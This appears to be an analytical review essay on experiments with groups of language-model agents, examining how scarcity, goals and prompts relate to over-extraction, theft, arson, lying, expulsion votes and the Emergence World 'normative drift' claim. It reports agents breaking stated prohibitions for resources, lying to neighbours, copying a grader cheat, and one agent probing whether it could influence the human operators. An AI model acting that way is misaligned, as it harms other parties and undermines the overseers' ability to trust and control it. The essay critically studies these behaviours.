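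At its usual size, the lake could yield 50 units a round and the group needed 35. In 52.5% of runs, the group lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving. In a second setting, the lake's capacity shrank to 65, so supply over the whole game exactly matched need. Everyone could survive if the group saved enough early on, but this happened in only 5% of groups. When capacity shrank to 56, no group kept everyone alive, but this is little evidence about the agents' behavior because the lake could no longer feed all five.

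Rehm's results show that scarcity makes survival much less likely, but not whether agents grab more when supplies are short. *Draining the Energy Commons* comes closer to testing that, because it kept need fixed and varied only how quickly the stock refilled. Four agents running the same model each managed the electricity of a household with a surplus by day and a shortfall at night. After using its own battery, each household needed about 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night from a shared reserve, or 11 for the group. The reserve refilled fastest when half full and not at all when empty. If it ran short, the public grid supplied the rest at a high price, so no agent could shut down.

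The agents could not communicate, attack each other or see what the others had taken. Each agent's prompt included an instruction to keep its own electricity running and a warning that heavy use would reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone. The table shows how far the reserve fell below half full, averaged over 24 rounds and then over ten runs. A score of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below half full, and 1 would mean it was always empty.

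| Fastest possible refill per round | Group's need per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 11 kWh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 kWh | 11 kWh | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 10.00 kWh | 11 kWh | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 9.17 kWh | 11 kWh | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

Every model's agents ran the reserve down as soon as need exceeded the fastest refill rate. At the slowest rate, they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. This then hurt the agents themselves, with more than 90% of their costly grid imports coming in the second half of the run.

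Scarcity may not have made these agents greedier. Agents that asked for 2.75 kWh every night, however much was in the reserve, would produce the same pattern. The reserve would hold while the refill covered the group's 11 kWh and run down once it did not. The actual requests suggest something like this. At least two of the three models seem to have cut back only a little when they needed to cut back more. In the first half of the slowest-refill runs, the GPT groups asked for about 9.5 kWh a round and the Grok groups for about 10.2, compared with their full need of 11. The Gemini groups asked for about 13.6, though some of that may have replaced energy they had put into the reserve themselves.

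The extra sacrifice would have been small. At the start, closing the gap between need and refill took less than 0.5 kWh per agent each night, and each agent could switch off 3 kWh of flexible use.

### Poor planning or deliberate taking?

*Draining the Energy Commons* used two calculations to judge whether the damage was avoidable. In one, a planner chose a single strategy for all four households to give the group the best service over time. In the other, each household looked after only itself. When each round counted 95% as much as the one before, both the planner and the selfish households kept the reserve healthy. The selfish households drained it only when they cared less about the future. At 90%, they did about as much damage as the language models had.

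Selfishness alone therefore doesn't explain the empty reserves, because an agent that cared only about its own supply would still have protected the reserve if it looked far enough ahead. The calculations consider only strategies that stay fixed throughout, and they depend on the choice to count a unit of grid power as twice as bad as a unit switched off. They also don't show why the models behaved as if they were impatient. The agents may have planned badly, misunderstood how the reserve refilled, or expected the others to drain it anyway.

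GovSim offers more direct evidence of bad planning. Piatti and colleagues asked each model, outside the group game, how much it would take from a given stock. No model chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time, and differences in this skill accounted for 92% of the variation in how long the models' groups lasted. Among the models that sometimes succeeded, groups over-used the stock by 22% more when they could not communicate.

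Piatti and colleagues also added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. The idea comes from moral philosophy, where one way to judge an act is to consider what would happen if everybody did it. But the sentence also gave agents the sustainable limit, so it may have helped because they no longer had to calculate the limit themselves.

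Longer reasoning does not reliably reduce the shortfall. *Draining the Energy Commons* tested it at the slowest refill rate, and Gemini's shortfall dropped from 0.46 to 0.10, while GPT's and Grok's did not improve.

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tested for deliberate taking by making it clear to agents that the act was wrong. Four agents running on the same model each needed 1 unit of power a turn to last 13 turns. They could draw from a shared battery or tap a power grid that supplied hospitals and homes. The prompt called tapping the grid forbidden and "a major ethical violation". In the scarce version, an equal share of the battery was enough to keep all four running. In the other two versions, every agent already had enough power to last without taking any.

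Mohammadi and Yavari tested eleven models, and five changed their behaviour significantly with the supply of power. Agents on Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never tapped the grid, however short of power they were. Groups on Qwen 2.5 72B tapped it 31.3 times per run when power was scarce, and still did so 19.7 times when power was most plentiful and they had no need to. The victims were people outside the group, so this is evidence that agents will break a rule to get resources, but only indirect evidence about how they treat each other.

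Agents can also deliberately take resources by lying. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined messages between trading agents and found that the odds of a misaligned message were 1.58 times as high when the sender's stock was low. The result depends on which models judged whether messages were misaligned. With different judges, the ratio fell to between 1.3 and 1.4, and it became plausible that there was no effect. With the strictest combination of judges, the ratio was 1.10. Even if the link is real, the agents may have been lying to obtain stock, or they may have failed to check their facts under pressure.

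### Taking too little

Some agents fail in the opposite direction, by taking too little to cover their costs. *Same Method, Different Task* told groups of four agents that they shared a stock of materials. In one condition, each agent started with a reserve of 50 and paid 20 in running costs in each of eight periods. To stay solvent, it had to take at least 13.75 per period on average, and it could take up to 36. Of the 60 agents on each model, 13 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15 on Llama 4 Maverick and 19 on Amazon Nova Pro became insolvent. The insolvent agents had taken between 11.7 and 13.4 per period on average.

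This experiment can't show whether agents in need would take from others, even though its result looks like strong evidence against the idea that need produces exploitation. The authors warn that the environment contained no real dilemma. The simulation granted every request in full, even when the stock was empty, and the stock always recovered, so no agent could harm another by taking more or help by holding back. The agents didn't know this, so they may have held back for the sake of a group that didn't need it, or they may have misjudged their own budgets.

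The finding that none of the 540 agents adopted maximum extraction comes from a questionnaire after the game, in which agents stated how much they would take for each amount that others took. The 47 insolvent agents could not answer it. In the game itself, agents sometimes showed less restraint at the end. When nothing carried over between periods, Claude agents took 17.7 units more in the last period than their mid-game average, as the last-round reasoning in the previous section would predict. When they had a reserve to protect, they took only 6.0 units more.

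### What the agents were told to want

Most of these experiments kept the agents' goal the same throughout, but *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) varied it. Five agents started with a stock of energy and used some for every token they generated, with larger models using more per token. They earned energy by answering exam questions, which the simulation called jobs. An agent that ran out shut down, but a donation could revive it. In some groups, each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, and in others it was to maximise the total energy of all agents. In both cases, the prompt also included an instruction to stay active. The agents ran on five small models from three developers, so the population was already mixed.

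With the selfish goal, no agent donated in the standard setting. With the shared goal, donations made up 29% of the actions of the agent running on Gemma4-E4B, one of the smallest models. Nearly all donations went to the two larger models, which kept running out of energy. One of these was active for 10.4 of the 30 rounds on average, up from 5.2 under the selfish goal, and the other for 19.2, up from 14.0. But the Gemma agent, which had never shut down under the selfish goal, shut down in two of five runs under the shared one. Every agent now used more energy than it earned, partly because the group kept reviving its least efficient members.

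Scarcity had less effect than the agents' goal. When Hansen and colleagues halved the number of jobs, the three small agents with the selfish goal still lasted all 30 rounds. The two larger ones ran out in every run, but they had also done so with the full number of jobs.

In a separate experiment, an agent could spend 10 energy to sabotage a job so that nobody earned anything from it. Agents did this only four times across all runs, and each time it was the Qwen3-8B agent with the selfish goal. This is weak evidence that the agents were peaceful, because sabotage used up a turn and earned nothing, so an agent trying to maximise its own energy had little reason to choose it. Hansen and colleagues also offered sabotage only when all twelve jobs were available, so the results don't show what the agents would have done in a shortage. However, agents with the selfish goal more often recommended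 the same job to several others, who would then have to split the reward, while choosing a different job for themselves.

### Voting a member out

In some runs, Rehm's fishing groups had a more forceful option. Agents could propose laws as short computer programs, preview their effects, and vote on them. A law could limit catches, move savings between members, or permanently expel an agent. In the worst shortage, agents had a reason to expel others because the lake could yield only 28 units a round, exactly enough for four agents that needed 7 each.

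Agents often proposed expulsion but rarely carried it out. Across all levels of supply, bills whose preview named a victim made up 16.9% of proposals, and only 1.6% of those bills passed. When fish were plentiful, the right to make laws raised survival without starvation from 52.5% to 75%, although the increase was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. In the worst shortage, the same right raised survival only from 0% to 2.5%.

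The reluctance depended heavily on how the expulsion was presented. Rehm tested two versions of one expulsion law. The version whose preview named an agent to be removed immediately received 8% of votes in favour, compared with 55% for a version that postponed the removal to a later crisis, so that the preview named no one. On seven of the eight models, agents were also less willing to support their own bill if the preview showed that it would remove them. Agents running on Qwen 3.5 122B backed their own bill 85% of the time when it would remove another agent and 3% of the time when it would remove them.

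Rehm then tried two changes in the worst shortage, and each raised survival without starvation to 27.5%. When the agents could reason at greater length, they proposed and passed more expulsions, and all eleven successful groups had removed at least one member. When the group instead had a treasury of 100 units, which members could share out by law, proposals to expel almost disappeared, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Since the lake, the need and the voting rules stayed the same, this is some of the best evidence that a shortage can lead agents to consider harming each other, and that relieving it can stop them.

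### Why the results differ

Whether agents could attack, and what they gained by it, explains much of the disagreement. In Sugarscape, an agent that killed a neighbour took all of the neighbour's energy, while sabotage in the Energy Society brought in none. GovSim's original agents and the four households had no way to attack. Where agents can attack, the contest model from the previous section is a fair guide, because seizing in that model also depends on what it yields.

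The goal agents are given affects their behaviour, but they can become violent without a selfish one. Masumori and Ikegami set no goal, and GPT-4o agents still killed their neighbours. A goal had its clearest effect in the Energy Society, where it changed how generous agents were. The other experiments that gave agents a goal of self-preservation didn't test them without it, so we can't tell how much the goal contributed to the thefts that snats saw or to the empty energy reserves.

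The risk of death doesn't fully explain how much agents take. The households emptied their reserve despite having no risk of shutting down, while agents in *Same Method, Different Task* took too little even though they could become insolvent. A threat to an agent's survival can change its behaviour only if the model detects the threat, identifies what would remove it and prioritises that over its other instructions. We don't know which of these steps the insolvent agents failed at.

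More able models should do less accidental damage. In GovSim, groups lasted when their models could work out a sustainable catch. But ability could also make deliberate harm more effective, as it did when Rehm's agents reasoned for longer and expelled more members. Size did not explain which Sugarscape models attacked, since the attackers and the most capable peaceful models were all large.

Groups can also collapse for reasons other than short supply. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents of equal standing kept a shared pool close to full, while groups in which some agents had more power than others depleted it sooner and more often. *TerraLingua* (2026) observed agents in a simulated world under different levels of supply and found that aggression was highest when food was abundant. Moderate scarcity encouraged the agents to coordinate, because working together was then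 worth more. This is the opposite of what the Sugarscape trials suggest, and *TerraLingua*'s design is closer to a fair test of scarcity.

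## What happened when models from four developers shared a simulated town?

Emergence World gave agents a simulated town with more than 40 places to visit and over 120 tools to use, whereas the experiments in the previous section gave them only a handful of possible moves. The town was made by Emergence AI, which Angelo (2026) describes in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* as an enterprise AI startup. Starting in late March 2026, Akkil and colleagues ran five copies of the town for 15 days each, with ten agents per copy. In four copies, all ten agents ran on the same model: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth copy had agents running on all four models.

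The study shows how differently four models handled the same economy, and what happened when their agents depended on each other for income. It can't show whether scarcity makes agents exploit each other, because all five towns had the same rules and starting resources.

### Life in the town

The town's clock and weather matched New York's, and agents could read live news and search the internet. At the start of every turn, the software gave each agent a fresh prompt with its role, personality, memories and relationships. The prompt also listed where the other residents were and roughly how many credits each had. The agent then called tools one at a time and ended its turn by naming its mood. Many tools worked only in specific places, so an agent had to go to the town hall to vote and to the library to do research.

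Any agent could propose a law, which passed if 70% of the agents supported it. A separate language model, the Town Hall Administrator, then carried it out. The Administrator could amend the constitution and create or remove residents, but only after a successful vote. Victims of a crime could file a complaint at the police station, but Akkil and colleagues describe no police force or automatic penalty, so an offender faced little risk unless its victims retaliated or the town voted to punish it.

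### Earning enough to stay alive

Each agent had four needs, scored from 0 to 100: energy, knowledge, self-care and influence. Only running out of energy was fatal. Energy fell constantly, and every prompt included the warning "YOU WILL DIE if it reaches 0%". To restore it, an agent had to go home and pay in ComputeCredits, the town's currency.

Agents began with three credits each. To earn more, they pitched their recent achievements at a landmark called the Victory Arch, where grants were available every few days. A pitch had to link to evidence, such as a blog post or a record of code the agent had run. The other agents then voted on who, if anyone, deserved the grant.

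An agent that was short of credits could ask a neighbour for some or steal them. A theft took everything the victim had, up to ten credits, more than three times what any agent started with. The thief had to be close to the victim, and the victim and any bystanders always learned who the thief was.

Agents could die only by running out of energy or by losing a vote on their removal. Unlike the agents in the Sugarscape experiment, they had no tool for killing a neighbour. The tool list gives the effect of a punch as "Damages target", without explaining what the target loses. Theft and arson were probably more dangerous. A victim of theft might be unable to pay for its next recharge. A fire closed a building to everyone for four hours, and because agents recharged at home, setting fire to a neighbour's house at the right moment could have left the neighbour without energy.

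The paper doesn't give the price of a recharge, the size of a grant or how fast energy fell. We therefore can't calculate how many agents the town could support, or tell whether one agent's survival ever required another's death.

### Mixed messages about violence

Every agent's prompt included advice on restoring influence. One suggestion was to "assert social dominance through physical interactions" such as punching, intimidating, kissing, flirting and hugging. The next sentence described physical violence as criminal. An agent could also gain influence by getting a law passed or publishing a blog post, but another language model rejected posts that were too short, lacked a picture or showed little effort. Punching another agent took much less work, but so did hugging one, which was legal. No agent therefore needed violence to restore its influence.

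The wording on other crimes was similarly equivocal. The prompt described theft as "not recommended" as well as illegal. The arson tool came with advice to use it only "if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which reads like guidance for playing a role.

Several roles also encouraged conflict. Anchor, the conflict mediator, was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations". Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, was instructed to "take what you can", and Flora, the resource strategist, could use its resources to "destabilize rivals".

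Akkil and colleagues write that the rules also banned deception and hoarding, and that agents could find the rules in the town's constitution. But the prompt and tool descriptions they print contain no ban on either, and the five founding articles of the constitution don't mention violence, theft or arson. Those articles do condemn idleness, calling stagnation "a breach of the Social Contract".

Akkil and colleagues included the criminal tools to confront agents with moral dilemmas. Every town had the same prompts, so their wording can't explain why one model's agents committed hundreds of crimes and another's committed none, though it may explain why there was so much crime overall. The wording also makes the differences between models hard to interpret. A model whose agents throw punches in a role-playing town may be more willing to harm others, or just more willing to play a rough character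 when a prompt offers one.

### Four towns with one model each

The table combines survivor and crime counts from Akkil and colleagues with the number of laws proposed in each town, from Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society*. Crimes are completed punches, thefts and acts of arson.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Proposals | Articles added to the constitution |
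|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 59 | 15 |

On the first day, Claude's agents passed a dozen measures, including a tax on inactive agents and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Over the whole run, 98% of their votes were in favour, which Akkil and colleagues regard as rubber-stamping. The town had no recorded crime, though some agents lied about being out of credits to get more from their neighbours.

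In Grok's town, fighting started within hours. Blackbox punched Anchor, who immediately punched back. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor, then stole its credits. Anchor replied, "Return double or face town-wide conflict bounty on YOU!" That reply was an attempt at coercion, unlike the punches and the theft. By the end of the day, five agents had committed violations, and the retaliation continued until the town died out.

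Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' view that agents turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The Grok town is a counterexample, as its agents were punching and robbing each other within the first 90 minutes of the conflict. A short test would have shown this violence, but not how long it lasted.

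GPT-5-mini's ten agents did very little. Two proposals reached the town hall, and nobody voted on either. The agents declared only one relationship, and three or more agents visited fewer than a quarter of the town's buildings. According to Akkil and colleagues, the agents died because they failed to take the actions needed for survival. The published results don't show whether they never worked out how the economy functioned or understood it but attended to other things.

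Gemini's agents kept committing crimes at a fairly steady pace until the end, and all ten survived. They declared more relationships than any other town's agents, covering 43 of the 90 possible pairings (counting each direction separately). Akkil and colleagues call the town's condition a "shared hallucination" because its agents kept up elaborate stories that didn't match the records of what had happened. The agents still kept themselves supplied with energy.

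Prohibited acts made up a similar share of what agents did in both towns, 5.3% in Gemini's and 4.6% in Grok's. Gemini's town had far more violations in total because it lasted almost four times as long. Despite the similar rates, Gemini's population survived intact and Grok's disappeared.

The four towns showed every combination of violence and survival, so the number of crimes in a town didn't predict whether its agents lived.

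Even in Grok's town, we can't assume that the violence caused the deaths, because Akkil and colleagues don't report how those agents died. They do report that the town's Mira repeatedly told others it was dying and needed a credit, while it held about 15 credits and never recharged. They cite this as deception, but it also suggests that at least one agent in that town could have paid for energy and didn't.

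### Flora, Mira and the mixed town

Each role in the mixed town went to an agent running on one of the four models. The table shows which model each role used and the violations that Akkil and colleagues attribute to each agent.

| Agent | Role | Model | Arson | Thefts | Punches and threats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | Resource strategist | Gemini | 28 | 9 | 77 | 114 |
| Mira | Behaviour analyst | Gemini | 25 | 11 | 66 | 102 |
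| Anchor | Conflict mediator | Gemini | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Blackbox | Intelligence specialist | Grok | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Anvil | Capability architect | Grok | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Genome | Agent scientist | Grok | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Horizon | World explorer | GPT-5-mini | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Spark | Innovation leader | GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kade | Risk researcher | Claude | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Lovely | Community anchor | Claude | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

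The total of 237 doesn't match the 352 crimes in the company's own tally, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The sixth column, which Akkil and colleagues call "violations", evidently includes threats as well as punches, because Kade's one entry there was a threat.

Two agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations (91%), so most of the town's disorder came from them rather than from the population as a whole.

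Their roles don't fully explain this. Flora's instructions encouraged it to destabilise rivals, and Mira's were to run social experiments on the other residents. But Anchor, the only agent whose instructions recommended physical confrontation, committed just three violations. The underlying model doesn't fully explain it either, because Anchor also ran on Gemini. Each role in the mixed town went to only one model, so a single run can't separate the effects of role and model.

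Akkil and colleagues report that Flora's fires escalated from three buildings on day 4 to 12 on day 12. By day 10 Flora had burned the library and Kade's home twice each, and Kade had responded by making a threat and stealing twice. They give Flora's total as 56 fires, but their table lists only 28 for Flora and 55 for the whole town, so the 56 may include other agents' fires.

Scarcity poorly explains most of these crimes. Only theft directly brought in credits, and it made up 24 of the 237 violations. Arson earned nothing. Flora may have burned buildings to weaken its rivals, but Akkil and colleagues report no motive. Two thirds of the violations were punches and threats, which the prompt had listed as ways to gain influence.

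The mixed town also had the most contested politics. Gizmodo reports that 37% of its proposals failed, the highest share of any town. The population that produced the fires also gave and paid credits voluntarily at the highest rate, more than three times that of Gemini's town and five times that of Claude's.

Akkil and colleagues suggest that mixing models may have limited the escalation, because the mixed town's crime total fell between the extremes. But we would expect an intermediate total even if mixing had no effect. In single-model towns, Gemini agents averaged 68.3 crimes each, Grok agents 18.3, GPT-5-mini agents 0.2 and Claude agents none. At those rates, the mixed town, with three Gemini agents, three Grok agents and two of each of the others, would have had about 260 crimes. The actual total was 352 by the company's tally and 237 by the paper's. By the same calculation, five agents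 would have survived, two Claude and three Gemini, but only three did. These results give no sign that mixing helped, though one run is too little to conclude that it did harm.

### Mira's vote for its own removal

The town voted to remove Mira, with Mira casting the deciding vote. In its diary, Mira called its vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Akkil and colleagues describe the vote in the company's announcement but don't mention it in their paper. They present it as a milestone and say it followed a breakdown in governance and in the agents' relationships.

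The vote record shows that an agent will sometimes support a measure that ends its own participation, but Rehm's fishing agents rarely backed a law whose preview named them for expulsion. We know much less about why Mira did it. The language model that wrote the diary entry had days of conflict in its memory and a prompt that repeatedly encouraged it to find deep truths about itself, so the entry may be a dramatic ending to the story rather than an accurate account of why Mira voted that way. The announcement also omits what the proposal accused Mira of, how the others voted and whether Mira had enough energy left to survive.

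The same announcement describes Mira testing whether its posts on the town billboard could influence the humans running the simulation. Akkil and colleagues write that they had not explicitly programmed this awareness of the simulation's limits. But Mira's role was to run experiments that influence behaviour, and every agent's prompt mentioned secrets to uncover "in Emergence World and beyond", so experimenting on the operators was a small step from those instructions.

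### Seven deaths and a halt in crime

Of the seven deaths in the mixed town, only Mira's has a published cause. The other six agents may have run out of energy through neglect, lost their credits to thieves, found their homes on fire when they needed to recharge, or lost a vote as Mira did. Akkil and colleagues write that the logs are public, but in a June 2026 copy of the project's online repository, they still listed the record of every tool call as "coming soon". Without a dated record of each agent's energy, credits and final actions, nobody outside the company can establish how the six died.

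Kade and Lovely, the two Claude agents, were probably two of the three survivors, which would mean that seven of the eight agents on other models died. The evidence is a letter they wrote to welcome Lux, a new resident that the remaining agents had voted to create late in the run. In it, they described Lux's arrival as raising the town's population from three to four. The town hall marked the proposal to create Lux as implemented, but Lux never appeared. Lovely also built a five-column brick monument to agents that had died earlier.

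The three surviving agents in the mixed town held very unequal shares of credits. Akkil and colleagues measured the inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 in a large group when one member has everything. The survivors scored 0.59, close to the maximum of 0.67 that the standard formula allows for three agents, so one of them must have held about nine tenths of their combined credits.

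Crime in the mixed town rose steeply until 8 April and then levelled off. The company's announcement links the levelling off to the seven deaths, and Desmarais (2026), in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, repeats the link. The paper offers two other possible explanations, that the behaviour had run its course or that the population had developed some restraint.

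The deaths are the simpler explanation. Mira alone committed 43% of the violations in the paper's breakdown, and if Flora died too, the agents responsible for nearly all of them were gone. The probable survivors running on Claude had committed three violations between them in the whole run, so a town where they were the majority would have little crime even if no agent changed its behaviour. The timing also fits. Flora's fires reached 12 a day on day 12, about 9 April if the run began on 29 March. Crime seems to have stopped near its peak, as it would if the main offenders died, whereas growing restraint would more likely have reduced it gradually.

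The exact timing is uncertain, however. A language model that Akkil and colleagues used to check every logged action for violations kept finding dozens a day until 12 April. Its count is less reliable because it includes failed attempts and agents' mentions of earlier crimes. The paper doesn't compare each survivor's violation rate before and after the deaths, which would be necessary to test for restraint.

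### Reasons for caution

All of these figures come from one run per town. Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each configuration several times and that the general outcome was consistent, but they don't say how many times or how much the numbers varied. The reported consistency makes it less likely that GPT-5-mini's extinction was a fluke, but it gives little support to findings that depend on a few agents, such as the concentration of crime in Flora and Mira or the vote that removed Mira. Akkil and colleagues decline to rank the models or make causal claims about them.

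They also chose cheaper models instead of each developer's best, because running ten agents for 15 days was expensive. The version of Grok they used did not reason at length before acting. Developers have since released more capable models. On an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) scores 150.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two months later, scores 155.1. The results are a poor guide to how these developers' current agents would behave. In the June repository, they announced a second season with newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and a reasoning version of Grok.

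Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusions. In the announcement, Akkil and colleagues argue that neural networks alone can't reliably keep agents within limits, and they recommend "formally verified safety architectures", meaning software with mathematically proven restrictions on what agents can do. Gizmodo points out that the company sells such a product. The recommendation may still be sound, since an agent with no arson tool can't burn down a library. But the experiment didn't test it, because every town had the criminal tools and none had a verified safeguard.

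## Did peaceful agents learn to coerce from the others?

The best-known claim about the simulated town concerns its two Claude agents. In the company's announcement, Akkil and colleagues write that Claude agents had been peaceful in isolation but "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in a mixed population. They suggest that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers, which they call normative drift. If they are right, a developer could test a model thoroughly among copies of itself and still release one that steals once it interacts with other firms' agents.

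The claim that peaceful agents learned to coerce from the others rests on three acts by one Claude agent on one day, all against an agent that had burned down the Claude agent's home. They are decent evidence that a Claude agent can retaliate, but only weakly suggest that it learned this from the others.

### Kade's three acts

Kade, the town's risk researcher, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By day 10, Flora, a Gemini agent, had burned Kade's home twice and the shared library twice. Kade then used the intimidation tool on Flora, with a message that ended "You burned 27 buildings. And I'm still here", and afterward stole from Flora twice. Akkil and colleagues record no other violations by Kade in 4,122 actions. Lovely, the other Claude agent, committed no violations in 4,046 actions, so the announcement is wrong to use the plural "agents".

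It is also doubtful that any of the three acts was coercion. In its message, Kade lists what Flora had done but doesn't demand anything or say what it would do next, and the thefts didn't require Flora to do anything.

Kade's second theft from Flora is a little odd if the first one worked. A successful theft sends the thief running home, so Kade would have had to get close to Flora again, and would have gained little unless Flora had held more than the ten-credit limit or had since received more credits. Going back for so little would look more like anger than need. But the first attempt may have failed, and Akkil and colleagues don't report how much Kade took.

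### Which models changed most?

A violation rate is the share of an agent's actions that were prohibited. The table compares each model's rate in its single-model town with its rate in the mixed town. The last column shows how many violations the model's agents would have committed in the mixed town at their single-model rate. The Gemini and GPT-5-mini figures in that column are approximate because they rely on action totals calculated from rounded rates.

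| Model | Rate in its own town | Rate in the mixed town | Violations in the mixed town | Violations expected at the single-model rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% | 10 | 105 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% | 219 | about 275 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5 | about 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% | 3 | 0 |

The largest change was a fall in Grok's coercion rate of about four percentage points, roughly a hundred times as much as Claude's rose. If Claude's three acts are proof that mixing makes agents more coercive, then by the same reasoning the table also shows a much larger effect in the opposite direction.

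Akkil and colleagues report Grok's improvement and explain it as drift in the other direction, caused by a "low-violation majority" around the Grok agents. Later in the same discussion, they credit the Claude agents with carrying on their research despite a "high-violation majority". Both phrases describe the same ten agents. "Low-violation" is the better description, because six of the ten had violation rates below 1% and only Flora and Mira exceeded 3%. This means that most of the neighbours Kade could have learned from were peaceful.

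An explanation can't be tested if the majority can be whichever kind of agent fits the result. A stricter version would be that agents move towards their town's average, which was about 1.4% in the mixed town. Claude's agents barely moved towards that average, and Grok's fell past it to less than a third of that rate.

The comparison also mixes up model and role. Grok's 4.6% is an average over all ten roles, while its 0.4% covers only three (Genome, Anvil and Blackbox). The mixed town's three Gemini agents had rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%, so role, or chance in a single run, can make a large difference. Akkil and colleagues compare the same role across towns only for Kade, which had a rate of 3.6% in the all-Grok town.

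Even if role doesn't explain the change, Grok's agents could have become more peaceful without absorbing anyone's norms. In their own town, punches and thefts set off chains of retaliation. In the mixed town, each Grok agent had two Grok neighbours instead of nine, and perhaps fewer neighbours that would start a fight or return a punch. The published results don't show how often anyone attacked them.

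Lying is another test of the claim. Akkil and colleagues checked suspected lies against the town's records and confirmed 18 by Claude agents in the all-Claude town, mostly false claims of having no credits. They confirmed none by Claude agents in the mixed town, even though Gemini agents told most of the confirmed lies there, so Kade and Lovely evidently did not learn to lie from the other agents.

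We can't conclude that the mixed town made Claude agents more honest, though, because it had only two of them, while the all-Claude town had ten. The suspected lies also came in bunches, since an agent that made the same false claim to five neighbours counted five times. All 29 suspect statements in the all-Claude town, including 11 that were part of openly declared experiments in deception, came from about six episodes. At that rate, two agents would produce about one episode, so finding none in the mixed town isn't surprising.

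The daily count of those statements in the all-Claude town was zero until 7 April, about day 10, and then rose to 29 by the end. Claude agents' behaviour therefore changed late in a long run with no other developer's model present. Kade's acts also came on day 10, so some of the change that Akkil and colleagues attribute to the presence of other developers' models might be due to the passage of time.

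### Could it have been chance?

Kade committed no violations in the all-Claude town, but it took only 1,826 actions there, fewer than half as many as in the mixed town, so it had fewer chances to commit one. If Kade was equally prone to violations in both towns, how likely was it to have a clean record in the all-Claude town?

Its mixed-town rate was 3 in 4,122. If every action carried that same small risk, independently of the others, the chance of no violation in 1,826 actions would be

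(1 − 3/4,122)^1,826 ≈ 0.26.

Kade would have had a clean record about 26% of the time even if its disposition, its neighbours' conduct and everything else had been the same, so the difference is poor evidence of a change.

The assumption of independence is clearly false, because Kade's three acts came on the same day, against the same target and after the same fires. They are closer to one event than to three. Counting them as one event in 4,122 actions raises the chance of a clean record in the all-Claude town to 64%.

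This comparison covers only Kade, but the other nine Claude agents in the all-Claude town committed no violations either. Akkil and colleagues don't publish the town's total number of actions, but it would be about 18,000 if all ten agents were as active as Kade. The table repeats the calculation for all Claude agents.

| Agents compared | How the acts are counted | Violations expected in the all-Claude town | Chance of none |
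|---|---|---|---|
| Kade only | Three separate acts | 1.3 | 26% |
| Kade only | One episode | 0.4 | 64% |
| All Claude agents | Three separate acts | 6.7 | 0.1% |
| All Claude agents | One episode | 2.2 | 11% |

The third row seems to rule out chance only if the acts are independent. If they are counted as one episode, the figure returns to 11%, which is suggestive at most. Every row also treats the mixed-town rate as exact, although it is based on at most three acts. That rate isn't constant either. Kade's 4,122 actions include the days after most of the town had died, when few agents were left to threaten or rob.

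Someone burned down Kade's home in the mixed town but not in the all-Claude town. It is reasonable to suspect that something about the mixed town contributed to Kade's behaviour, but this difference has nothing to do with learning.

### Learning or hitting back?

The models did not change during the run, so an agent could "learn" only through the text that its software stored and included in its prompts. This text covered the agent's memories, its relationships (with a heading for tensions), and a short list of core beliefs called its "soul". By day 10, Kade's stored text could have contained a new norm, such as "stealing is acceptable here", or a grievance, such as "Flora burned my home". Either could lead Kade to steal from Flora, but only the norm would also put the other agents at risk.

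Kade took only from Flora, and only on day 10. It threw no punches and set no fires, though these were Flora's and Mira's most common crimes. If Kade had adopted a general norm, we would expect it to rob or threaten whoever was convenient, to do so more as the days passed, and to continue after the worst offenders had gone, but it did none of these things. We might also expect some change in Lovely, which lived in the same town, but there was none. By contrast, *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a DeepMind experiment with 100 agents in which one discovered how to cheat an automatic grader and others adopted the trick within half an hour, some after initial reluctance.

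Retaliation fits the record better. A retaliating agent offends only against those who have already harmed it. Akkil and colleagues describe Kade's acts as "retaliatory violations", but they present the episode as an illustration of drift. That use of the term would cover any change in behaviour that other agents provoke, so every composition effect would count as drift. An agent that retaliates may have had the same disposition all along. The all-Claude town had no arsonists, so there was no chance to observe how Kade would respond to arson.

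The distinction matters to anyone running such agents. If Kade was retaliating, removing Flora should make it peaceful again, and Lovely and the other bystanders were never at risk. If Kade had adopted a norm, it might keep stealing without Flora, and other agents might learn the norm from it.

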